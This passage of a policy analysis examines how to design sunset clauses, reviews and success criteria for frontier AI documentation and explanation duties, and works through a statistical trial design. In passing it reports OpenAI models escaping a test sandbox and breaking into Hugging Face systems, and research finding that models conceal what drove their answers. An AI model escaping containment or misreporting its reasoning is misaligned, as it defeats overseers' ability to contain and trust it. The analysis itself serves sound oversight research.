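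| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework, reasons for changes, annual audits from 2028 | None | Yearly audits of developers, not of the law | None | Independent auditors |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, training summary; risk assessment and incident reports for the largest models | None | Whole Act by August 2029, then every four years | Indicators "as appropriate"; the Code sets none with targets | European Commission |
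| Utah, AI Policy Act | Disclosure that a customer is dealing with AI | July 2027 | Yearly reports on the learning laboratory | None | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| June 2026 draft | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports, audits every six months | Three years after enactment | Yearly reports from January 2028 | None | Director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
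| FRONTIER Act, July text | As in the June draft, plus registration and yearly compliance audits | None, except for emergency orders | Framework rules yearly, thresholds every two years | None | Under Secretary of Commerce, Government Accountability Office |

None of the seven combines an expiry date, a review and success criteria, so none meets the definition used for regulatory experiments. Utah's Act and the June draft have expiry dates and yearly reports, but neither requires anyone to evaluate whether the disclosure duties work. The EU Act requires a full evaluation and mentions indicators, but it has no expiry date, and the indicators do not yet exist.

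### The dispute over three years

The June draft put the same time limit on two very different provisions, the developers' duties and the ban on state laws. Most of the public argument was about the ban. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so the sponsors had reason to propose a shorter ban.

Many state politicians still thought three years was too long. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that technology companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. Fiefia, one of the signers, said at a Washington panel in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but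 wanted states to keep control of matters such as children's safety and fraud. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had the opposite worry, that the regime would end before it matured. The draft's deadlines partly support this. Developers would owe transparency reports from enactment and incident reports from about month 6, but the framework and audit duties need not start until month 12, so they might be in force for only two years. Reports from the first year of any reporting rule also mostly reflect how well companies understood the forms.

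Auditors might also hesitate to enter the market. Suppose an auditor has to spend $12 million on experts and secure facilities to serve a developer, and earns $2 million above its running costs on each audit. The four rounds before expiry would earn it $8 million, and a three-year renewal would add six more rounds, worth $12 million. The auditor expects to break even only if it thinks renewal is at least one-third likely, and a cautious firm would want better odds. If few auditors enter because of the end date, the reviewers may wrongly conclude that independent audits are impractical.

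Expiry would leave only a partial gap, however, because the ban on state laws would end on the same day and California could presumably enforce SB 53 again. Companies would move to similar rules, and the main losses would be what the federal regime had added, especially the six-monthly audits and the Center's accumulated expertise.

There is also a good case for renewing frontier AI rules only if evidence shows that they work. Nobody has yet shown that published frameworks and transparency reports reduce the risks they describe. The drafters took much of the text from state laws that were less than a year old or not yet in force. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations may fit the models of 2030 badly, and repeal is slow once companies, auditors and officials have built their work around a rule. A federal law that displaces state laws also stops states from trying alternatives, so a mistake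 would affect the whole country.

Fiefia's remark about a lifetime also supports this case, since a rule for fast-changing technology needs early review. But the same rapid change creates the main danger, which is that a stalemate in Congress could remove the duties just as they mattered most, because models in the third year would probably be far more capable than those in the first.

Putting both provisions on one date reduces the risk of stalemate. Firms that want a duty to lapse can normally wait for Congress to do nothing. Under the June draft, inaction would also have ended their protection from differing state laws, giving them a reason to ask for a vote. This works much like Listokin's penalty sunset. The incentive isn't secure, though, because each provision has its own expiry sentence, and Congress could extend the ban on state laws in a large spending bill while letting the audits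 lapse. To make the incentive last, drafters would have to tie the provisions together so that neither could continue without the other.

Without success criteria, the three-year limit would not have required evidence that the regime deserved renewal. Cato's objection is strongest against a term that starts at enactment. Starting the term on the day companies first had to publish their frameworks would add a year of evidence without making the regime permanent. The duties and audits could also last longer than the ban on state laws.

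The November revision weakens the case for an expiry date but not the case for a review. If stricter state laws survive, states can keep testing alternatives alongside the federal rule, and a weak federal law would do less harm because states could add to it. Companies would lose the single national standard they wanted, so they would have one less reason to seek a renewal vote.

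## What would count as success for a documentation or explanation duty

Lawmakers have to decide what frontier developers' documents are for before they can set a success criterion for the duties to produce them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues hoped that disclosure would help consumers, the public and future policymakers make better decisions. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, describes the aim of SB 53 as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. SB 53 will have served that purpose if it leads to a better law in 2029, even if it never prevents an accident. Lawmakers also want the documents to make catastrophes less likely, which is much harder to test.

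### From a published document to less harm

Suppose a developer publishes a transparency report warning that a model gives unreliable answers about drug doses. The warning protects a patient only if it is correct, someone at a hospital understands it and chooses different software because of it, and that choice prevents an injury.

| Link | Possible indicator | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
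| Published | Share of required documents that appear on time | Post a document that contains almost nothing |
| Complete | Share of required items with a specific answer | Fill every heading with standard text |
| Accurate | Share of sampled claims that an outsider confirms from the company's records | Write claims too vague to be false |
| Understood | Share of readers who can correctly answer questions about the document | Write for the questions, or test only experts |
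| Used | Number of officials, customers and journalists who can name what they used it for | Count page views instead |
| Changes a decision | Number of releases, purchases or inquiries that would have gone differently without it | Cite the document to support a decision already made |
| Reduces harm | Incidents, compared with an estimate of how many would have happened without the duty | Define incidents narrowly |

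Publication is the easiest link to measure, but it is a weak criterion on its own. Suppose developers publish all 100 documents that a law requires, and 80% of the remaining documents get through each of the six later links. Only about 26 of the 100 then help to reduce harm. A reviewer who counted only publications would report complete success whether 26 documents helped or none did.

Lawmakers care most about harm, but they can't judge the duty by harm alone. Catastrophes are so rare that a few years without one provide almost no evidence of whether a rule works. Smaller incidents are more common, but a reporting duty also changes how many of them officials hear about. For example, developers might have 20 incidents in one year and report 30% of them, so officials count 6. If the duty then improves both safety and reporting, developers might have 15 incidents the next year and report 60%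 of them, so officials count 9. The official count would rise by half even though the true number fell by a quarter.

Legal definitions also distort the count. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI did not have to report this to California. SB 53 covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety tests like OpenAI's. The state's yearly totals may therefore leave out one of the best-known AI incidents of 2026.

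Data on harm can mislead reviewers even when there is plenty of it. Los Angeles County has made restaurants post hygiene grades since 1998, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness had fallen by about 20% as a result. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined this finding with more data and found no evidence that the grades had reduced illness. A salmonella outbreak had raised admissions in Southern California before the grading began, and its end had looked like an effect of the rule. The correction took 16 years, even though the rule covered thousands of restaurants. The June draft would have covered five large developers, giving reviewers far fewer firms to compare.

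The most useful criteria therefore come from the middle of the chain, between publication and incidents. Accuracy matters most, because people who trust a wrong document may be worse off than people who have none. Lawmakers could make timely publication a minimum condition, judge the duty mainly on accuracy and on whether anyone used the documents, and report incidents without using them to decide whether the duty succeeded. They would still need to set a threshold and a burden of proof, as for any other rule.

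### Scoring what developers disclose

The best-known measure of completeness is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have compiled since 2023. They score each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses how it tested a model for risks. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers can build products on, so the index covers some companies that don't train frontier models.

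| Edition | Companies | How the researchers got the information | Mean score | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Searched public sources | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Asked companies to submit reports, using the same 100 indicators | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies' reports for seven, the researchers' own search for six, with revised indicators | 41 | 95 |

In the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), developers earned 62% of the available points for disclosing their models' capabilities but only 24% for disclosing risks.

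The rise in 2024 came largely from the change of method. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators, but let companies add facts they had never published. Each did so for an average of 16.6 indicators, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). This is encouraging for a documentation duty, because many companies evidently had the information and supplied it when asked a precise question. It also means the 21-point rise doesn't measure a change in what companies chose to publish unprompted.

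The fall in 2025 is just as hard to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several existing ones stricter, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time. Judging by the published group averages, these four averaged roughly 22 points and the other nine companies roughly 49. The newcomers therefore account for about 8 points of the 17-point fall.

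Some of the decline was real. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. Even so, a law judged by whether the mean score reached 50 would have passed in 2024 and failed in 2025 partly because the researchers had changed which questions they asked and which companies they scored.

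Index scores also measure disclosure but not its accuracy. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish test results but give too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has already seen the test questions will look more capable than it is.

The 2025 edition could still be useful as a baseline for SB 53 because the researchers had finished scoring by October 2025, three months before the law took effect. A reviewer would have to use only the indicators that match the law, such as those on risk evaluation, outside evaluators and risk thresholds, and not those on water use or pay for data workers. For companies that sell in Europe, the baseline would not be entirely free of regulation, because the European duties had already begun in August 2025.

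### An experiment with model cards

A model card is a short document that describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. In October 2022, about 43% of the models on Hugging Face had one. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed these 32,111 cards and found that 74% described the model's training, but only 17% had a section on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation.

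Only 2% had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had generated 85% of those sections with identical template text. A law that counted completed sections could raise that 2% to 100% in the same way, without any developer considering environmental impact.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which one of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote cards averaging about 600 words for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes. The researchers compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models that received no new card.

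Downloads rose by 29% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for the 16 models that got their cards in the second week of the experiment, while the comparison group did not change significantly. Downloads rose by 2.2% for the 26 models that got theirs a week earlier, against 2.4% in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch, but it fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, so it does not easily explain why only one batch responded. The result is suggestive, but the sample is small.

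*Learning From the Best* (2026) later found something similar without an experiment. It examined the cards of 18 popular models on Hugging Face, and 12 had explicit sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. But teams with more money and skill probably build better models and also write better cards, so this does not show that the cards attracted the users.

Download counts are a poor measure of whether a safety rule works. An honest section on limitations should persuade some people not to use a model for some purposes, which could lower the count. An evaluator of a documentation duty would need to find out whether the people who decided against a model were those whose purposes it didn't suit, for example by asking customers which models they had rejected and why.

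### The first documents under SB 53

SB 53's duty to justify changes to a frontier AI framework helps outsiders only if they can tell what changed. Zhu (2026) examined whether they can in *Silent Revision*, collecting every retrievable public version of twelve developers' frameworks and tracing 710 commitments across twelve revisions. For the eight revisions that came with some explanation, Zhu checked whether someone who read only the developer's explanation would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction.

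Developers failed to identify 252 of 392 material changes, or 64%. The figure drops to 30% if a general hint about the type of change is enough. Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Developers failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. In one case, Google DeepMind's threshold for dangerous acceleration of AI research had given twice the 2020 to 2024 rate as an example. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said the company had sharpened its capability levels.

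SB 53 has had no visible effect so far on how often developers identify their changes. Developers left 60% of changes unidentified in the three revisions before January 2026 and 67% in the five after it. Only two companies appear in both periods. Google DeepMind's unidentified share fell from 75% to 48%, while Anthropic's rose from 56% to 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law helped or hurt.

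Zhu blames the drafting, which lets a developer comply by explaining why it rewrote its framework without listing what it changed. Zhu would require a list of every material change and its direction, or a marked-up copy that shows all edits. Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies, but it did not publish one for its largest revision.

An important weakness of the study is that Claude models did much of the classification and all of the independent checks, and Claude's developer is one of the companies in the study. Zhu decided the disputed cases, but no second person coded the data. The exact percentages could shift by several points with different coders. Two other Claude models that recoded a sample agreed closely on the direction of changes, but less well on whether a developer had fully announced them.

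The share of material changes that readers can identify is one of the most promising indicators for a review of SB 53. It has a definition, a baseline from before the law took effect, and public source material. Developers could game it by burying an important edit among hundreds of cosmetic ones, so they should also have to mark which edits are material.

A dispute in February 2026 shows a problem with the next link, understanding. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards that OpenAI's framework requires for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but also called its own wording ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). If a watchdog and the company can't agree on what a published promise means, officials will have trouble enforcing it. A reviewer could measure a framework's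 clarity by giving it to several readers with a hypothetical model and recording how often they agree on what the developer has to do.

Others object that nobody routinely checks the documents. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 requires developers to disclose what they intend to do but does not verify what they actually do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group campaigns for stricter AI laws, but the statute supports this point.

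*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) argues that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but has little incentive to do so because officials can later use its written reports against it. That should deter plain falsehoods, but it does little to discourage vague claims, which no later evidence can contradict. A test of accuracy should therefore also count how many claims are specific enough to check.

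### Whether anyone reads the documents

In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that disclosure laws in general rarely work. For one to succeed, they say, lawmakers must ask for the right facts, companies must supply them properly, and readers must notice, understand and use them. People face far too many disclosures to study each one, and longer documents usually make the problem worse. Evidence on consumers supports their argument. When Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to online software shops, only one or two in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read little of it.

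Hardly any chatbot users will read a frontier AI framework, so a law that depended on them doing so would fail. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by the American policy scholars Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, accepts that many disclosure rules fail but finds that some succeed when the information fits into decisions people already make and companies care how those people respond. The readers who matter are often regulators, journalists, campaigners and rival companies, who act on what they learn or pass it on.

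The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made banks report where they lent money. Few borrowers looked at the figures, but community groups and newspapers used them to show that banks lent less in some neighbourhoods. Regulators could consider a bank's lending record when it asked for permission to merge, so banks had a practical reason to care what the figures showed.

Frontier AI documents already have readers of this kind, including the Midas Project and the researchers behind the Transparency Index. Google's late model card for Gemini 2.5 drew scrutiny from British lawmakers, according to Stanford HAI. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers graded companies on safety and failed xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, which probably affects what it asks reviewers to grade. But companies can't easily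 dismiss all these readers, because the readers have different aims and funding.

The weak point in the comparison with banks is that California has no power to approve or refuse the release of a model. An expert who finds a flaw in a transparency report can do little more than embarrass the developer or write to the attorney general. The reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is therefore stronger for a documentation duty that feeds into an official decision, such as the approval requirement in the proposed MONITOR Act, or into large customers' purchasing rules.

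Reviewers can look for use by these specialists instead of by the public. For example, they could count how many of the confidential summaries that developers send to the Office of Emergency Services led officials to ask a follow-up question, and examine what changed as a result. Staff could inflate the count by sending routine queries, so reviewers should read a sample of the questions.

Documents can also affect the people who write them. A team that knows it must publish its test results may run a test it would otherwise have skipped. Wan and colleagues report that the 2024 index led companies to set up internal processes for transparency. This benefit can occur even if nobody outside the company reads the documents, so a review that counts only readers will miss it. Evaluators with access to internal records could look for tests a company added, or releases it delayed, while preparing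 a report.

### Checking the reasons for a safety judgement

When a developer explains why it considers a risk acceptable, reviewers can check the explanation's evidence and logic even if nobody understands the inner workings of the model.

Suppose a developer concludes that its model adds little to the risk of a biological attack, because novices who used the model did no better in the laboratory than novices without it. Reviewers can ask how many people took part and whether they used the version the company released. They can also ask whether a result for novices supports a conclusion about trained biologists. If the test was too small to detect a large benefit, the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, whatever the true risk is. METR carried out a review of this sort and found in February 2026 that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

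To measure this, two reviewers could separately mark each step of the argument as supported or unsupported. The evaluation would report the share of steps both accept and how often they disagree. Frequent disagreement would mean the reviewers' standard is too vague for evaluating a law.

A developer could raise its score by making fewer and safer claims, which reviewers can limit by listing in advance the questions every explanation must answer. It could also write its reasons after the decision, so reviewers need internal records to compare the published reasons with those that staff wrote down before the release. If a developer has named conditions under which its judgement would no longer hold, as the EU's code of practice requires, reviewers can also check whether it reconsidered when those conditions arose.

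If the share of supported steps rises from 50% to 70%, developers may have improved their safety work, hired better writers or met more lenient reviewers. Having the second year's reviewers re-mark some of the first year's documents would show whether reviewers had become more lenient. A well-supported argument can still have a false conclusion, and an explanation that exposes a bad judgement before release is a success for the duty even though it scores badly.

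### Explaining how a model reached an answer

A duty to explain a model's outputs is much harder to judge, because reviewers often have no reliable account to compare the explanation with. Language models readily describe how they reached an answer, but the description can be wrong. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

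*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what determined their answers. The researchers slipped hints to the answer into test questions, picked out cases where a hint had changed the model's answer, and checked whether the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the study shows that a fluent explanation can leave out what decided the answer.

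Interpretability researchers try to avoid this problem by examining a model's internal activity directly. In April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that governments should not yet make companies use interpretability, because the field was so young that it was unclear what a law should require. He preferred a duty to disclose safety practices, including how a company uses interpretability to test models before release.

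Amodei runs a company that a mandate would bind, but later developments support his view. He hoped that by 2027 interpretability could reliably detect most problems in a model. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey reported in an update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team that fully explaining how a model works had proved difficult. The team will concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. It has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A law could already require developers to disclose which tools they used and how often those tools were wrong, and reviewers could judge compliance as they would for any other documentation duty.

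Explanation rules are difficult to draft even for systems much simpler than frontier AI. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in drafting them, run by a team from Carnegie Mellon and Yale in the summer of 2023. Over ten weeks, a sociology student drafted rules for AI used in medicine and lending, and a computer science student tried to comply with each draft, both advised by academic supervisors. To find loopholes, the computer science student often also wrote a deliberately bad explanation that still met the rule.

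They ran into several problems:

- Ordinary words turned out to be ambiguous. An early draft asked for the "confidence" of each result, which could mean the model's own score, its accuracy or something else. The next attempt referred to industry best practice, but no agreed practice existed.
- Limits on length backfired. A draft that allowed only three lines of text left the engineer unable to give what she considered an adequate explanation, so the team dropped the limit.
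- The early drafts concentrated on data and fairness, which the public debate had made familiar. The drafter found it harder to say what users need from an explanation.
- Bad explanations were easier to recognise than good ones were to define. In one deliberately flawed model for predicting sepsis, the explanation said that age counted heavily for patients over 50 and hardly at all for younger ones. The reviewers sensed that something was wrong, and their questions exposed the model's bias.
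- Technical evidence could not prove that users understood. In the sixth week the team realised that only studies with real users could do that, yet the draft from the seventh week still did not require any.

The team ended optimistic because seven weeks of drafting had produced rules that both sides found reasonable. But this was one small team using public data and models far simpler than a frontier model, so the result is weak evidence about whether a legislature could do the same. Trying to comply badly with a draft is still worth copying, since it exposes loopholes before companies find them.

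User studies would not be enough for frontier models, because people can understand an explanation and still be misled by it. A success criterion would also have to measure whether the explanation is true, which reviewers can partly test without seeing inside the model. If the model's explanation for rejecting a loan application is low income, a tester can raise the income, leave everything else unchanged and see whether the decision changes. The indicator would be the share of explanations that correctly predict the new decision.

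Developers could train models to do well on the kinds of change that testers usually make, so testers would need to vary the changes and keep them secret. The method works best for a single decision with a few clear inputs. It is much less useful when a model has spent hours on a software task and thousands of small choices have shaped the result.

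## A three-year trial of a documentation duty, worked through

Suppose Congress wants frontier developers to publish a fuller transparency report with each new model, and to learn within three years whether the extra detail is useful. The numbers in this trial are illustrative, and officials running a real one would replace them with figures from their own baseline.

The ordinary report is roughly what California already requires. The fuller report would add who tested the model for dangerous abilities, how long they had, the worst results, and what the company changed in response.

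The main indicator is the share of 20 fixed safety questions that an independent reader can answer correctly from the report alone. One question might be how many days, if any, people outside the company spent testing whether the model would help with biological weapons. Another might be how often testers got past the safeguards in the company's worst result. An evaluator with a legal right to see company records prepares the answer key. Vague or false passages do not raise the score because they do not give the reader the correct answer.

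The readers should be people who might use the reports, such as state officials, journalists and hospital purchasing staff, and not only AI safety researchers, who can fill gaps from their own knowledge. The person marking the answers doesn't know which kind of report each reader had. The evaluator publishes half the questions in advance and draws the rest from a published list of topics, changing them every six months so that developers can't tailor their reports to the questions.

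The industry will want a say in writing the questions. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that lawmakers must first define what an AI audit would measure, and suggested drawing on international standards bodies. A standards body could write the safety questions too, as long as developers don't hold most of the seats on the committee.

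In this example, readers of ordinary reports can answer 45% of the questions, and the sponsors expect readers of the fuller reports to answer 65%. Lawmakers decide in advance that a gain of less than 10 percentage points would not be worth the paperwork.

### Which reports go into the trial

A trial of transparency reports can include more companies than a trial of audits. The June draft would have required audits only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but transparency reports from every frontier developer above $50 million, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. If ten companies qualify and each releases three new or substantially modified models a year, the trial would produce 30 reports a year.

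The trial needs a comparison group, and it is better to draw lots for each release than to pick five companies at random and require the fuller report only from them. Every company would then write some fuller reports and some ordinary ones. The statute would have to authorise the lottery expressly, because the D.C. Circuit struck down the SEC's fee pilot. Officials would draw each company's sequence before the trial starts and reveal each result only when the company gives notice of a release, so that no company could time its releases to suit the draw.

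### The timetable

The clock starts on the day the duty first binds anyone.

| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| −12 to 0 | Congress has funded the evaluator, who fixes the questions and scores the 30 ordinary reports published that year as the baseline |
| 0 | The lottery and the duty begin |
| 0 to 3 | Companies get used to the format; readers score these reports, but the main analysis leaves them out |
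| 3 to 18 | Data collection for the main analysis, about 37 reports |
| 18 to 24 | Analysis, outside review and publication of the evaluator's report |
| 24 to 33 | Hearings and a vote |
| 36 | The duty expires unless Congress has renewed it |

The verdict uses data from only 15 of the 36 months, but that is more than twice as many months of data as the SEC's short-selling pilot produced in about the same time. The lottery continues until month 24, and readers keep scoring reports until the duty expires, so legislators will have newer figures when they vote.

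The baseline year shows whether the 45% figure is right. It also lets the evaluator throw out questions that every reader gets right or that two careful readers answer differently.

*Frequently Asked Questions, Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, says the June draft ends its ban on state laws after three years to force Congress to stay engaged as the technology and the case law change. The sponsors did not plan the three years around a test, and an expiry date can serve their purpose without producing any evidence.

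### How many reports the trial needs

By the same standard as in the restaurant example, an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, a rise from 45% to 65% needs this many answers in each group:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.45 × 0.55 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ 0.20² ≈ 93

That would be enough if the answers were independent, but answers from the same report resemble each other. If the correlation between them is 0.1 and each report provides 20 answers, each group needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many answers. That is about 270 answers, or 14 reports, per group.

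Asking more questions hardly helps, since each group would still need 12 reports with 40 questions per report. The correlation matters more. A correlation of 0.2 would raise the requirement to 23 reports per group, so the evaluator should estimate the correlation from the baseline year before anyone settles the length of the trial.

With 37 reports, the lottery puts about 18 in each group. That gives roughly a 90% chance of detecting a 20-point gain, but about a 35% chance of detecting a 10-point gain.

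Answers also cluster by developer, because some companies write better reports than others year after year. The trial therefore assigns individual releases to groups by lot. When every company appears in both groups, stable differences between companies largely cancel out. If officials instead assigned five whole companies to each group, they would need about 23 reports per group after a year, with an assumed correlation of 0.05 between answers from different reports by the same company. Five companies would have published only 15. Because each new report from the same five companies adds less information than the last, each company would have to publish about 26 reports, which would take almost nine years.

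The drawback of this design is that teams will probably paste parts of their fuller reports into later ordinary ones. If that raises the ordinary reports from 45% to 50%, the gap shrinks to 15 points and the chance of detecting it falls to about 68%. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the ordinary reports with those from the baseline year, although a rise could have other causes.

### Why serious incidents can't decide the verdict

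Congress would rather know whether the duty prevents harm. Assume that the industry would be expected to have 12 serious incidents, such as a model breaking out of its test environment, in three years without the duty, and that applying the duty to every release would halve that number. Officials use a one-sided 5% test, so they credit the duty only if a count that low would occur less than 5% of the time if the duty had no effect. With 12 incidents expected, the count has to be 6 or lower. If the duty really halves the expected number to 6, the count will be that low only about 61% of the time, so the duty would fail the test in about two trials out of five.

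Even that is optimistic, because it treats the 12 as known, when in practice it would be a count from the previous three years and also subject to chance. After 12 incidents in the earlier period, officials would need to see 4 or fewer in the later one, and a duty that halves the risk would produce that result only about 29% of the time. Even with a known rate, reaching roughly 80% would require an expected number of about 20, which would take five years at four a year.

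A reporting duty also reveals more incidents, so the official count can stay level or rise while safety improves. The evaluator should therefore publish the count, with an explanation of each case, but keep it out of the decision rule.

### The decision rule

The statute sets two side conditions. First, the evaluator compares ten claims in each fuller report with company records, and at least 90% of the claims must be true. This catches false statements that the 20 questions miss. Second, the median fuller report must cost its developer no more than $200,000 to prepare.

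| Result | Test | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Clear success | The gain is at least 10 points, the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0, and both side conditions hold | Every release carries the fuller report from month 24, and a bill to renew the duty for six years gets a vote by month 33 |
| Clear failure | The gain is below 10 points and the upper end of the interval is below 20 | Nobody has to bring a renewal bill, and the fuller report ends in month 36 |
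| Mixed | The gain passes, but a side condition fails | The renewal bill must contain a remedy named in the statute: outside checks before publication if accuracy failed, or a shorter report if cost did |
| Too little evidence | Any other result, or fewer than 14 reports in either group | The trial runs for 12 more months, once only, and the lottery continues |

The test for failure uses 20 points, the gain the sponsors promised. The statute has to include the figure so that nobody can lower it afterwards.

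With 18 reports in each group, the interval extends about 12 points either side of the estimate. Before the side conditions, the three possible verdicts on the main indicator then have these chances:

| True gain | Clear success | Clear failure | Too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 90% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 points | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| 0 points | 2.5% | 88.5% | 9% |

A wrong verdict in the middle row does little harm, because lawmakers said they would be almost indifferent about a duty with a true gain of exactly 10 points. The trial is good at separating a duty that delivers what its sponsors promised from one that does nothing.

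If the first evaluation finds too little evidence to decide, the evaluator would use all reports up to month 33, about 37 per group, and the interval would narrow to about 9 points either side. A second evaluation report in month 36 would give Congress a year to act before the new expiry date. If the second result is also unclear, the requirement for the fuller report lapses. Testing twice makes a useless duty more likely to pass by luck, but the total chance of that stays below 5%.

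Congress would still be free to ignore the verdict.

### Models change faster than three years

Fiefia's complaint that three years is a lifetime in AI applies to trials as much as to bans on state laws. Frazier's model statute ends state experiments after 18 months because he thinks major advances in models take about that long to develop. An 18-month trial of this duty would be too short, since three months of settling, six of analysis and twelve of law-making add up to 21. If Congress could act in six months, three months would be left for observation, enough for about four reports in each group.

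The lottery gives some protection against rapid change. If models improve sharply in month 10, they do so for both groups, so the comparison remains fair. But the list of questions still goes out of date. Readers might still be answering questions about biological weapons when the new worry is models that copy themselves to outside computers.

The answer is an early review triggered by a specific event. The June draft contains two provisions that could serve as models. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the government could have ordered an extra audit after a critical safety incident or a substantial modification, and auditors might have had to file a supplemental report when unexpected capabilities cast doubt on an earlier finding.

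A trigger that is too sensitive would keep the evaluator in permanent review. If serious incidents average four a year, at least one will occur in 63% of quarters, but four or more will occur by chance in only about 2%. The statute could start a review whenever a quarter has four or more serious incidents, which would carry about a one in five chance of a false alarm over three years. It could also require a review after any incident that causes death.

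A jump in capability is harder to define. A finding by an outside body, such as METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, is better than the thresholds in developers' own frameworks. Those thresholds would be convenient, but developers choose them and can move them. Someone must be able to make outside findings regularly, which requires access that companies currently grant by choice.

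The early review should be narrow. Within 90 days the evaluator would report whether the questions still cover the main risks and whether the duty covers the right companies. New questions would apply only to later reports, and readers would keep answering the old ones. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend that policymakers be able to replace the measure used to decide whom a law covers, as well as change the threshold's value. The review should not judge the duty itself, because a few months of reports can't support a verdict. If the evaluator finds that the duty has become irrelevant, Congress can bring the vote forward.

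### Good behaviour until the vote

The ten companies know when the duty will be judged, so they can adjust their reports to influence the decision. Some may write excellent reports until month 33 and then let the quality slip, and others may deliberately write poor ones so that the duty is judged a failure.

A company that wants the duty to fail can do little on its own, because no company supplies more than about a tenth of the reports. If one of the ten refuses to improve, the average gain falls from 20 points to 18. If three refuse, it falls to 14, and the chance of a clear success drops from 90% to about 60%. To discourage this, the evaluator should publish each company's score. A company that scored 45% while its competitors scored higher would then have to explain the difference, and it would still face the duty's ordinary penalties for incomplete reports.

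Scoring has to continue after the vote, because companies may slacken once the law is renewed. After renewal, every release carries the fuller report, so about 15 reports arrive each half-year. The renewed law could set a floor of 55% and require a new review whenever the average for a half-year falls below it. If quality holds at 65%, chance alone would trigger a review less than 2% of the time. If quality slips back to 50%, the average would fall below the floor in the first half-year about 84% of the time. This check takes little extra work, because the questions, the readers and the access to records are already in place.

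It can't catch a company that keeps its reports readable while doing less of the work they describe. Only people with access to the company's records can notice that, which is a reason to continue the accuracy checks after renewal.

### When the duty lapses

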